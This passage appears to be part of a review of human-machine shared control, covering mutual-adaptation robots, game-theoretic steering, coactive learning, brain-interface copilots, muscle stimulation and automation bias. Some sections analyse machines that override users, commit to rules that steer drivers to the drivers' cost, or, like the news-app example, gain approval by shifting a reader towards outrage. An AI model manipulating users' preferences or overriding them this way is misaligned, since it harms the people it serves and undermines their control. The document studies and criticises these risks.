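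This avoids the wheelchair problem because the machine compares whole plans instead of averaging two commands. But it still assumes that the person has a goal and keeps it.

### A person who may or may not adapt

People sometimes pick a poor goal, such as guiding a robot to a grasp that will slip or stacking something heavy on something fragile. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that tries to change the person's mind in such cases. In the paper's example, a user steers a robot arm towards the left of two bottles, but the robot has information that the right one is a better choice. The robot can start moving right and see whether the user follows.

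Whether this is worthwhile depends on the user. In their bounded-memory model, Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that people judge what the robot is doing from only its last k actions. If the user can tell that the robot is pursuing a different goal, then at each step they switch to the robot's goal with probability p, which the researchers call the person's adaptability, and otherwise keep their own. A move that would suit either bottle gives the user little reason to switch, because it doesn't reveal which one the robot is going for.

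The robot gets a reward for reaching a bottle and loses points for every step on which it seems to disagree with the user. Suppose the right-hand bottle is worth 4 points more than the left-hand one, the robot loses 1 point per step of disagreement, and the task takes 10 steps. If the user has a probability p = 0.5 of switching at each step of disagreement, the robot can expect about 2 such steps, so it should insist on the right-hand bottle. If p = 0.1, it can expect about 6.5, so it should give in.

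The robot has to estimate p from the user's behaviour. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to p = 0.1 and p = 0.5. It moves right for three steps and the user keeps pushing left. A user with p = 0.1 would do this 73% of the time and one with p = 0.5 only 12.5% of the time, so the robot now assigns a probability of about 85% to the user being stubborn (p = 0.1). If it continued to move right for the remaining seven steps, it would lose about 4.7 points on average, more than the 4 it stands to gain.

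Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method with 51 people who used a robot arm to clear a table. Teams did significantly better than when the robot followed the person's preference, and people's trust in the robot stayed high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that in each of three settings, including one in which a person and a robot carry a table together, mutual adaptation worked better than having only the robot adapt, and trust ratings were comparable.

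However, the researchers decided which goal was better and programmed the robot with that choice. In a kitchen or a hospital, the robot's designers might choose wrongly, and the person might have a reason that the robot can't detect. The person's preference counts in this model only through the penalty for disagreement, which the designers also set, and if that penalty is small, the robot will override almost anyone.

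People can also adapt to a robot without copying its plan. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes people who learn what a robot can do and change their own actions in response. The robot can therefore choose an action mainly to show the person what it can do.

### The pair as a game

In the bounded-memory model, only the robot plans ahead. Game theory can model both parties as planning ahead. Each tries to minimize its own cost function, which depends on both their actions.

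Suppose a driver wants the car one unit towards the inside of a bend and the lane-keeping program wants it at the centre, which is 0. Call the position the driver steers for h and the position the machine steers for m. Neither likes fighting the other, so both costs include the gap between h and m:

Human cost: ½(h − 1)² + ½(h − m)²

Machine cost: ½m² + ½(h − m)²

If the machine holds still, the driver's cost is lowest at h = (1 + m)/2, halfway between what the driver wants and what the machine is doing. If the driver holds still, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h/2. Suppose both start at their own goals, h = 1 and m = 0, and each repeatedly responds to the other's last position. Then (h, m) moves to (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375), and eventually settles at (2/3, 1/3). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can lower its cost by changing only its own action.

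A driver who has learned how the machine responds can do better. The machine will end up at h/2 wherever they steer, so they can replace m with h/2 in their own cost, which is then lowest at h = 0.8, with the machine at 0.4. Steering further towards the inside draws the machine along, so the driver gets closer to the line they want with less resistance. Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the party that anticipates the other is the leader. If the machine anticipates the driver instead, the same calculation gives h = 0.6 and m = 0.2.

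| Situation | h | m | Human cost | Machine cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither anticipates | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Human anticipates | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Machine anticipates | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Both minimise the total cost | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The party that anticipates the other's response, the leader, moves the outcome closer to its own goal. The leader gains little, and the other party loses much more. If the two cooperated, each would do as well as the leader does, but cooperation is unstable because each could do slightly better by deviating alone.

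In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had people play movement games in which they competed for control while trying to save effort. Pairs mostly ended up at Nash equilibria. People who played both sides themselves, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions.

The machine can gain even more by committing to a rule for how it will respond. Suppose it always steers twice as far as the driver in the opposite direction, so that m = −2h. Moving towards the inside now creates more conflict, so the driver's best choice is h = 0.1. The machine's cost falls to 0.065, while the driver's rises to 0.45 even though the driver is still responding sensibly. A limit on the motor's torque, like the one that lets drivers overrule lane-keeping systems, would prevent the machine from enforcing such a rule.

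### Testing the game on people

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested whether people reach these equilibria. They recruited 20 people online for each of three experiments. Each person moved a cursor left or right to make a rectangle as small as possible. The rectangle's height showed the person's cost, which depended on both the cursor's position and a number that a learning program adjusted out of sight. The game worked like the steering example but used different formulas, chosen so that each equilibrium put the cursor in a different place.

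In the first experiment the program reduced its own cost by gradient descent, repeatedly taking a small step in whichever direction lowered the cost. The researchers varied how fast the program did this. When it didn't move at all, people settled near the Nash equilibrium, with the cursor at −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. When it responded almost at once, they settled near +0.2, the equilibrium in which the human leads. By the game's formulas, that shift cuts the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.08 and leaves the program's cost unchanged.

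Speed wouldn't have mattered if people had also been using gradient descent, because both would have stopped at the same place at any speed. Instead, people seem to have tried a position, watched what happened to the rectangle, and tried another. When the program was fast, what they saw already included its response, so they could act as leader without knowing that a program was responding to them.

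In the second experiment, the program learned how people responded to it. It ran pairs of slightly different trials, measured how far the person moved, and chose the best rule given that response. People then adapted to the new rule, and the program measured again. The theory predicts that this process ends in an equilibrium where each party is right about how the other will respond. Both parties' rules shifted toward this equilibrium, but the change in their actions wasn't statistically significant.

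The shift benefited the people and left the program worse off. So anticipating the other party isn't always an advantage, at least when that party keeps adapting too.

The third program didn't model people. It compared two slightly different rules, shifted its rule in the direction that lowered its own cost, and repeated this ten times. At the start it matched the cursor exactly. The theory predicts that if it followed the cursor only 5/11 as far, the person's best position would be 0, the program's target. People's actions moved close to 0 and the program's cost fell to about its minimum, although its rule hadn't fully reached the predicted one.

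Chasnov and colleagues describe this as a machine effectively controlling people who are still responding optimally. People's predicted cost is 0.096, compared with 0.08 for the first program at its fastest and 0.144 for a program that never moved. So in this game, being steered was better for people than having a partner that didn't respond. With other formulas, being steered could be much worse, as the steering example shows.

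Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the speed experiment with groups of 30 in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, but let either people or the program control two numbers instead of one. Faster programs again moved people from the Nash equilibrium towards the equilibrium in which the human leads. The program did best at a middling speed, partly because its ideal point in this game lay halfway between the two equilibria.

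In another test, one group saw a circle that showed only their current cost, like the earlier rectangle, while another saw a grid of shaded dots around the cursor that showed their cost at nearby positions. The extra information shifted people towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them, and at a middling speed it raised their costs.

The reason is probably that the dots showed what would happen if the program stayed where it was. If someone moved towards the lighter dots, the program would respond and change the colours. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the dots most when they couldn't anticipate the program. The extra information may not account for the whole effect, because the two displays also differed in other ways, with one using size and the other colour. But the result is a useful warning to designers who want to make a machine observable that a display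 can show the machine's current state accurately and still mislead people if it leaves out how the machine will react to them.

### Learning from small corrections

People in these games could always see a cost. A machine that recommends routes or drafts text has no such number. Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims introduced coactive learning in 2012 to deal with this. The machine proposes something, the user returns a slightly better version, and the machine learns from the difference. The user doesn't have to give a score or find the best answer.

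Each possible answer y to a request x has a list of features, written φ(x, y). The machine has a list of weights w, one per feature, and proposes the answer with the highest weighted total. The user has their own weights, w*, which the machine never sees. If the user changes the proposal y to ȳ, the machine updates its weights:

w_new = w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

For example, suppose a navigation program scores routes on speed and quietness and starts with weights of 1 and 0. It proposes a fast, noisy route with features (1, 0). The driver drags the line on the map to a slightly slower but much quieter route with features (0.8, 0.6). The program adds the difference, (−0.2, 0.6), to its weights, which become 0.8 and 0.6. It now scores the driver's route at 1 and its earlier proposal at 0.8.

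The measure of success is regret, which is how much worse the proposal was than the best possible answer, judged by the user's own weights. Suppose each correction closes at least a fraction s of that gap, and no feature list is longer than R (length here means the usual distance from zero). Then after T rounds:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (s√T)

where ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's weights. With R and ‖w*‖ both equal to 1 and s = 0.5, the bound is 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many rounds. If some corrections fall short of the fraction s, the bound gains an extra term, the total shortfall divided by sT. Occasional careless edits therefore do little harm, but a user who keeps making things worse can stop the machine from learning.

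The proof relies on the machine always proposing the answer that scores highest under its current weights, w. A correction therefore never scores higher than the proposal under those weights, so each update adds at most 4R² to the squared length of w, and after T rounds the length is at most 2R√T. Every correction that improves the answer for the user also moves w in the direction of w*, so a large total improvement would require a long w. The limit on the length of w therefore limits the total improvement to at most 2R√T‖w*‖. Regret is at most 1/s times the total improvement, and dividing by T gives the bound.

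In coactive learning, the machine and the user take turns, so it doesn't need a coactive system in the sense used here. It fits the way people correct coding agents, usually after the agent has finished. The bound also depends on the user's weights staying the same. If a driver starts to like fast roads because the program keeps suggesting them, they will correct the program less often, and it will appear to have learned.

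### Gaining approval by changing the person

A machine that plans ahead to win a person's approval can give them what they want or change what they want. Suppose a reader scores a news app's selection of stories each day for 10 days. The reader gives a varied selection 0.6 and outrage stories 0.5, but after three days of outrage stories comes to like them and gives them 0.9. Over the 10 days, the varied selection scores 6 points. Outrage stories score 1.5 in the first three days and 6.3 in the other seven, for a total of 7.8. An app that maximises total approval will therefore show outrage stories, even if nobody designed it to influence the reader.

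It's harder to say what the app should do instead. By the reader's original tastes, the app made the wrong choice, because ten days of outrage are worth 5 and the varied selection is worth 6. But after the ten days, the reader might disagree that the choice was wrong.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that developers who wrongly assume preferences are fixed can end up rewarding a system for influencing its users. The paper compares eight definitions of what such a system should aim for, which differ in whose preferences count and when. Each definition either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

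An app that maximizes only today's score would choose the varied selection, because what the reader will like next week doesn't affect that score. The app would have no incentive to change the reader's tastes, but it could still change them by accident. Using only today's score would also rule out help that people want, since a good language tutor is supposed to change what a student can enjoy reading. And it wouldn't suit the robot with the two bottles, which has to plan several steps ahead and is meant to get the person to switch goals.

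This kind of influence goes further than what Chasnov and colleagues tested. Their program changed what people did, but people still wanted a small rectangle. In the news example, the reader's own measure of success changes, so nobody can tell from the app's score that anything has gone wrong. The example shows only that the incentive exists. It takes experiments to find out whether people's judgement drifts when they use a system repeatedly.

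### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that the machine knows or can infer the person's goal or cost function. Chasnov and colleagues could predict where people would end up because they had set the cost functions themselves. Outside the laboratory, a machine has to estimate them. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that makes such estimates while a person moves their wrist. For one typical participant, the estimates settled in about 20 seconds. Following a target with the wrist is an easy case because the aim is clear and the person is moving all the time. A programmer who interrupts a coding agent twice in an hour gives it much less data for estimating their goal.

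The machine can also be wrong about how the person sees the task. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) reviews systems that try to update a person's understanding of a task. The systems it discusses assume that the machine's picture of the person's beliefs is accurate. If that picture is wrong, the machine might explain something the person already knows, or treat a sensible objection as stubbornness.

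The models also leave out most failures of attention. In all of them the person keeps responding, and none represents a driver who has stopped watching the road or doesn't realise that the lane-keeping system has switched off. A designer could add a probability that the person isn't paying attention, but would need data to estimate it and to work out how it changes as the machine gets more reliable.

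## Experiments on shared physical control

To model mutual influence, researchers need data on what people do when a machine moves the same thing they are moving. They have collected some with steering wheels, robot arms, cursors and people's own fingers. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) classifies 55 shared-control systems, from surgical robots to video games. Of these, 42 combine the person's command with the machine's, and 13 select one of the two. Combining commands can make it hard for a person to tell who did what, so some researchers measure the sense of agency (the feeling of having caused an action and its effects) as well as speed and accuracy.

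### Steering wheels that push back

A motor that helps to steer can make driving easier, but the benefit depends on how it shares force with the driver. In a simulator experiment in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control*, drivers held the wheel at "ten" and "two" and tried to stay in the centre of a 3.6-metre-wide expressway lane.

The steering motor's strength can be fixed or adapt to the driver. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* compared two fixed strengths with two adaptive schemes that estimated the driver's grip from electrical signals in the forearm muscles. In the most successful scheme, the motor applied less force as the grip tightened, on the assumption that a driver who grips harder wants more control. With this scheme, drivers steered with less force, turned the wheel less and had the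 lowest risk of leaving the lane. The other three kinds of guidance didn't significantly reduce that risk compared with no guidance.

Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior*, had 18 people make double lane changes in a simulator, moving into the next lane and back. Adaptive guidance reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane for attentive and distracted drivers, compared with both fixed guidance and no guidance. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the steering motor, which got them through the manoeuvre faster.

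Following the motor worked because its guidance was correct. These experiments compared different kinds of helpful guidance, so they can't show what drivers do when guidance is wrong or suddenly stops. But the loosened grip suggests that distracted drivers would do badly in both cases, since they would be holding the wheel least firmly when they needed to take over. They would also have little time. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so if it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it reaches the line in 1.8 seconds. Researchers could test this directly by shifting the motor's target or cutting its torque partway through a bend, then measuring how far the car moves before the driver corrects it.

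Grip is also an ambiguous signal, because a driver who has spotted a hazard and one who is panicking may both hold on tighter. A motor that gives way would help the first driver but might leave the second without the help they need. Testing lane changes on a clear simulated road doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Carrying a table together

Two parties carrying a table can disagree about the whole plan, whereas a driver and a steering motor often disagree by a few centimetres. Suppose a person and a robot have to turn a table to get it through a door. Either direction works, but one is better because it leaves the robot's camera facing the exit. The robot can follow the person's choice, insist on the better direction, or push for it and give way if the person won't switch.

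Nikolaidis and colleagues compared these three kinds of robot in a 2016 table-carrying experiment, which had 69 participants according to the review by Kumar and colleagues. As in their other tasks, mutual adaptation worked better than having the robot follow the person. A robot can apparently insist on its own plan without losing people's trust, at least when its plan is better and it stops insisting at the right point.

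In a 2021 experiment in the same review, 36 people negotiated with a robot by touch, and neither side had complete information. This is more realistic than programming the robot with the better plan. Table-carrying also tests whether two parties can agree on a plan, but agreeing doesn't guarantee that they will handle continuous forces well, as a driver and a steering motor must.

### Brain interfaces with a copilot

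A brain interface that uses electrodes on the scalp can only estimate the user's commands, because the signals it picks up are weak and noisy. In 2025 Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, added an AI copilot to such an interface. The copilot uses a camera and the decoded movements to infer the user's goal, then helps the user reach it.

According to *Data* (2025), the record of the team's published dataset, their decoder processes brain signals with a neural network, then smooths the result with a Kalman filter, which weighs each noisy new reading against the movement so far. The decoder also adapts to the user.

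UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an experiment in which four participants used a brain-computer interface with and without an AI copilot. Three had no motor impairment and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions. Everyone finished both tasks significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with it and couldn't complete that task without it.

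His cursor control also improved, by a factor of 4.3 according to the dataset record and almost four according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), which followed the journal publication. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who commented on the study for the centre, pointed out that it rested on a single patient and that the tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life.

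Fernández also wrote that the copilot helped without taking control away from the user. Faster completion can't establish that, because it doesn't show how much of the action came from the copilot. To choose one of eight targets, a person has to convey only three bits of information (three yes-or-no answers). If the copilot worked out the target early and did the rest, it would produce nearly all the movement, even though the person had chosen the target. That may be a good division of labour for someone who wants a glass of water, but it may not suit someone learning to control the arm.

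Running the copilot on meaningless brain signals would be one way to separate the two contributions. If it still moves blocks to the right places, the task requires little from the person. If it moves them steadily to the wrong places, the person is choosing the goal in normal use. Comparing the copilot's command with the decoded command at each moment would also show how often and by how much it corrected the user.

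Other researchers have worked on decoders that learn while their users learn. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reviews a system that adapts using error-related potentials, the signals a brain produces when a person notices a mistake. Users help train the system by reacting to its errors, without having to stop and correct it. Decoding accuracy rose by about 20% over a six-hour experiment with ten people.

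### Measuring the sense of agency

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people to rate it after each action, often from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). Such ratings measure what Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, call the judgement of agency, which people form afterwards. The paper distinguishes this judgement from the feeling of agency, which accompanies an action without reflection.

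Researchers measure the feeling of control indirectly, using an illusion about time called intentional binding. When someone deliberately presses a switch and a tone follows, the press and the tone seem closer together than they were. Nagai et al. (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, measured this illusion in 48 people. Participants watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds and reported where it was when they pressed a switch, or when they heard a tone 250 milliseconds later.

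Each person also judged the timing of a press alone and a tone alone. Compared with those judgments, people placed the press 36 milliseconds later and the tone 86 milliseconds earlier when the tone followed the press. The 250-millisecond gap between them therefore seemed about 122 milliseconds shorter.

Nagai et al. then used an electric current to make the finger press the switch. The tone still seemed early, but people no longer judged the press to be significantly later. The tone seemed early even after a current that only tingled and didn't move the finger. A shift in the perceived time of the tone alone is therefore a poor sign of agency, at least in this set-up, and Nagai et al. relied on the shift in the perceived time of the press to tell deliberate movements from forced ones.

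Ratings also have a weakness, because they depend on what people believe. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people shared a task with a computer. The participants' sense of time did not indicate that they felt agency, but they judged that they had caused the outcome if the experimenter told them so. In Didion and colleagues' own experiment, people gave a computer an instruction and it acted for them. Their time estimates suggested no feeling of agency over the final outcome, but they judged that they had caused it if the outcome was meaningful and their instruction was specific. The person and the computer took turns in that experiment, so the result may not apply to a shared wheel or cursor.

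### Moving a finger before its owner does

Electrodes on the forearm can make a person's finger tap sooner than they would have tapped it themselves. *Whose Touch is This?* (2022) describes a paradox in this kind of help. The device has to move people sooner than they would move themselves to be useful, but being moved early makes them feel that they didn't make the movement.

In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) looked for a timing of electrical muscle stimulation that would speed up people's reactions while preserving some of their sense of agency. Twelve people tapped a target as soon as it appeared on a screen, and the stimulation arrived at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target and 400 milliseconds after it. When it arrived with the target, people tapped within about 50 milliseconds, far faster than anyone can react to a light, and rated their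 agency at 1.25 out of 7. When it arrived about 300 milliseconds after the target, they rated their agency at 6.8 but saved no time.

Between these extremes, agency fell along an S-shaped curve:

agency = 1 / (1 + exp(0.017 · (g − 78)))

Here g is the time saved in milliseconds, and agency runs from 0 to 1. The curve gives 0.79 when the current saves no time, 0.65 at 40 milliseconds, 0.49 at 80 and 0.20 at 160. Kasahara and colleagues chose 80 milliseconds as the best compromise, which for a typical person meant sending the current 160 milliseconds after the target appeared. In the paper's subtitle they describe the acceleration as "without compromising agency", but agency at this timing is only about half the maximum.

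A second experiment with 12 new people tested that timing against three alternatives. In one, the current arrived with the target. In another, people relaxed and let the current move the finger. In the third, they tapped by themselves and felt only a tingle. The chosen timing made people faster than when they tapped by themselves. They felt more agency with it than when the current arrived with the target, but less than when they tapped by themselves.

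With the same timing, people who tried to tap were not significantly faster than people who relaxed, so the speed seems to have come mostly from the current rather than their own effort. But the average agency rating in the relaxed trials was only 1.1. One participant in the first experiment said of the 160-millisecond timing, "I actually believe I moved my finger too".

Kasahara and colleagues draw on a theory by the psychologist Daniel Wegner that helps to explain this. People feel that they caused an action if they intended it just beforehand, the result matches the intention, and nothing else seems to have caused it. At 160 milliseconds the person is already preparing to tap, and a tap follows. The researchers also put vibration motors on the arm to hide the tingling, which made the outside cause harder to notice. None of these conditions depends on where the force came from, so a person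 can feel responsible for a movement that a machine mostly produced, as long as it is the movement they wanted at about the time they wanted it.

This could also happen with a steering motor or a brain-interface copilot, although neither acts directly on the person's muscles. It would make the help more pleasant to use, but it would also make people's reports of how much they contributed unreliable.

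Nagai et al. used intentional binding and ratings to look for a good time to apply the current. Seventeen people lifted a finger off a switch and pressed it again, with the current arriving at one of six delays after the lift. Only the 20-millisecond delay both sped up the press and significantly shifted when people thought they had pressed. But the average shift was 23 milliseconds, the same as when people pressed by themselves and felt only a tingle. The shift in that comparison wasn't significant because people's answers varied more. People's ratings of agency didn't favour the 20-millisecond delay either, so the evidence for that timing is weak.

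### When the person doesn't want to move

Everyone in the tapping experiments wanted to tap as fast as possible, so the current never made anyone do something they had decided against. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve people who had to decide whether to move, tapping when a green light came on and keeping still when a red one did. With the older method, which sends the current at a preset time, they got 50.4% of trials right, because the current made them tap on red as well and they could rarely resist it. On those trials they rated their agency at 1.5 out of 7.

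A driver can push back against a steering motor with limited torque. A wrong command is much harder to overrule with muscle stimulation, which takes over the muscle the person would use to resist. Some participants stopped trying, and one said they "just stopped paying attention".

The new device speeds up a movement that the person has already initiated. A muscle's electrical activity begins shortly before the muscle produces force. The device detects the start of this activity and, less than a third of a millisecond later, sends a current to the same muscle, which makes it contract faster than the brain's own signal does. In a simple tapping task that required no decision, the device cut the average reaction time from 199 to 175 milliseconds.

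| Measure, in the task with red and green lights | Preset timing | Triggered by the muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Trials correct | 50.4% | 89.2% |
| Agency rating, green light | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Agency rating, red light | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Average reaction time, green light | 232 ms | 242 ms |

The new method is a little slower than preset timing, but it leaves the decision with the person. The device sometimes fired when people meant to keep still. The rating on green lights is a better measure of what shared movement feels like than the high rating on red lights. When the device works properly on red, it does nothing, so people are mostly rating their control over a finger that didn't move. One participant gave the device "like 40%" of the credit and their own brain 60%.

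Tanaka and colleagues didn't collect ratings for unassisted taps in this task, so the experiment shows that the new method preserves more agency than the old one, but not how much people still lose. Waiting for the person's own signal is still a useful principle for other shared controls. The system doesn't have to predict what someone will decide, but it can help only once they have decided.

### After the help stops

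Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, tested whether people stay faster after the electrodes come off. They first repeated the search for a good timing with 18 people and a more precise touch sensor. People kept at least half their sense of agency only if the current saved them no more than about 40 milliseconds, half the earlier figure.

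Seventeen of them then trained with three timings on separate days. The current arrived with the light, 40 milliseconds before the person's usual reaction, or after that reaction. Each day they did five sets of 30 taps, alternating between sets without the device and sets with it, and starting and ending without it.

After training with the middle timing, people were 8.1 milliseconds faster on average than before. After the earliest timing they were 3.9 milliseconds faster, which wasn't statistically significant, and after the latest they were 0.9 milliseconds slower. Kasahara and colleagues conclude that keeping a sense of agency is key to retaining the speed. Their results fit that idea but don't establish it, because the difference between the middle and earliest timings wasn't significant either. Some people also lost motivation when the current came too early, and one wanted to give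 up because they couldn't keep up with it. Lower motivation could explain a smaller gain even if agency doesn't directly affect how the body learns.

The experiment also measured people only in the minutes after training, so it can't show whether they were still faster the next day. It would be risky to expect the same benefit when steering guidance stops, because a driver who has been letting a motor hold the lane has to resume supplying force and attention, whereas someone tapping a button repeats the movement they have just practised with help.

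### Small groups and short sessions

Most of these experiments involved between 4 and 18 people. Groups this small can reveal large effects, such as the effect of a current that forces people to tap on red, but they can't reliably show that an effect is absent. In their last experiment, Nagai et al. tested ten people and found no significant difference in agency between assisted and unassisted presses. With ten people, a standard test comparing each person with themselves has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about as large as its standard deviation across people. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of agency.

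The participants were also a narrow group. In the muscle-stimulation experiments, their average age ranged from about 22 to 27, and men were the majority in most of the experiments. Older people react more slowly, which matters when the right timing depends on how fast someone would have moved without help.

Drivers in a simulator don't risk injury if they trust the steering motor too much. This lets researchers study mistakes safely, but it may also make drivers more willing to let go of the wheel. Instructions to keep both hands in set positions and stay exactly on the centre line also make the experiments less realistic, since few people drive that way in everyday life.

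Much longer studies are possible, at least for brain interfaces. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who used an implanted interface at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He used it to talk to his family and friends, control his computer and stay in full-time work. This study, too, had a single participant, and it tested the decoding of speech and cursor movements rather than a copilot. A copilot study that long could show whether a user's own control gets better or worse while the machine does much of the reaching.

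## Experiments on automation bias and over-reliance

A driver who shares the steering with a motor can feel it push, but someone who gets a warning or recommendation from a computer has no such signal and has to decide whether to believe it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people get this decision wrong, mostly in experiments where the machine gives advice and the person then responds. We can learn less from these experiments about a person and a machine acting at the same time, but they measure over-reliance well because researchers usually know the right answer and can compare people who have the machine's help with people who don't.

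### Missed events and wrong instructions

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. In a simulated flying task, students tracked a target while watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and signalled when to respond. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. The gauges were always accurate.

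When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, which psychologists call an error of omission. Students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events, so the events weren't hard to spot. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, which is called an error of commission. The omission result is easier to interpret, because students without the aid never received a wrong instruction, so there is no rate to compare with the 65%.

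In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias to complacency, arguing that both depend on how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. They check the gauges less often, and may look at a gauge without noticing that it disagrees with the machine. On this account, experts are affected as well as beginners, and training doesn't reliably prevent the errors.

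*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found automation bias even when people had only one task. This suggests that competition for attention doesn't fully explain the errors. In those single tasks, people may have erred because the machine's answer was hard to check.

### Pathologists with an AI estimate

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images had a time limit. The AI was a working cell-detection program, and the researchers didn't plant any errors. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors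 on the rest.

One way of sequencing DNA requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of the 560 assessments with the AI (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from it. In 29 assessments, an expert changed from a wrong answer to a right one. By this count, experts using the AI switched to a wrong answer slightly more often than to a right one, even though their estimates were closer to the truth on average. Time pressure didn't make switches to a wrong answer more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates further from the truth.

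The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of 25% in 100 assessments, and the experts had been right by themselves in 76 of those. Then 38 reversals would mean that the experts gave up half of the correct answers that the AI's estimate contradicted. But some reversals may have been unrelated to the AI. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and someone who wrote 24% the first time might have written 27% the second time without help. No group did both rounds without the AI, so the study can't show how many reversals the AI caused.

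Earlier medical studies give similar figures. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review in which people accepted 6% to 11% of such wrong reversals. They also cite a later meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

The researchers also measured how far the AI's number pulled people's estimates, which they treat as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has been given. A common measure is:

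weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. People usually give advice a weight of about 0.3, although 0.5 would generally be sensible for a well-meant, independent opinion. In a statistical model of the pathologists' answers, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as their own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure.

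This makes the wrong reversals harder to interpret. Suppose the true value is 22%, an expert first says 20%, and the AI says 40%. An expert who averages the two says 30%, which crosses the 25% line and counts as automation bias. But averaging would be a good policy if the AI were about as accurate as the expert. A single wrong reversal shows that the advice did harm in that case, but it takes a run of cases to show that the person gave the advice too much weight.

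### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline to answer when they aren't sure. Across five experiments, 3,132 people each answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered the questions incorrectly.

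People in the AI groups could choose whether to see the model's answer in the first four experiments, but it appeared automatically in the last one. In three of the experiments, some people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

| Share of questions people declined to answer | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
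|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without pay, people who had the AI got 9% of questions right, compared with 28% for people who didn't. If the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge, they would have got at least as many right as the other group, so some of them must have given up correct answers for wrong ones. They were also much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for people without the AI in Study 2, the only study that measured confidence.

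Payment helped a little. In Study 2, paid participants asked for the AI's answer on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and got 17% right instead of 10%. They still almost never declined, and it cost them money. Under the payment rule, paid participants with the AI lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, while those without it lost about 8. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but the effect was similar with and without the AI in all three experiments.

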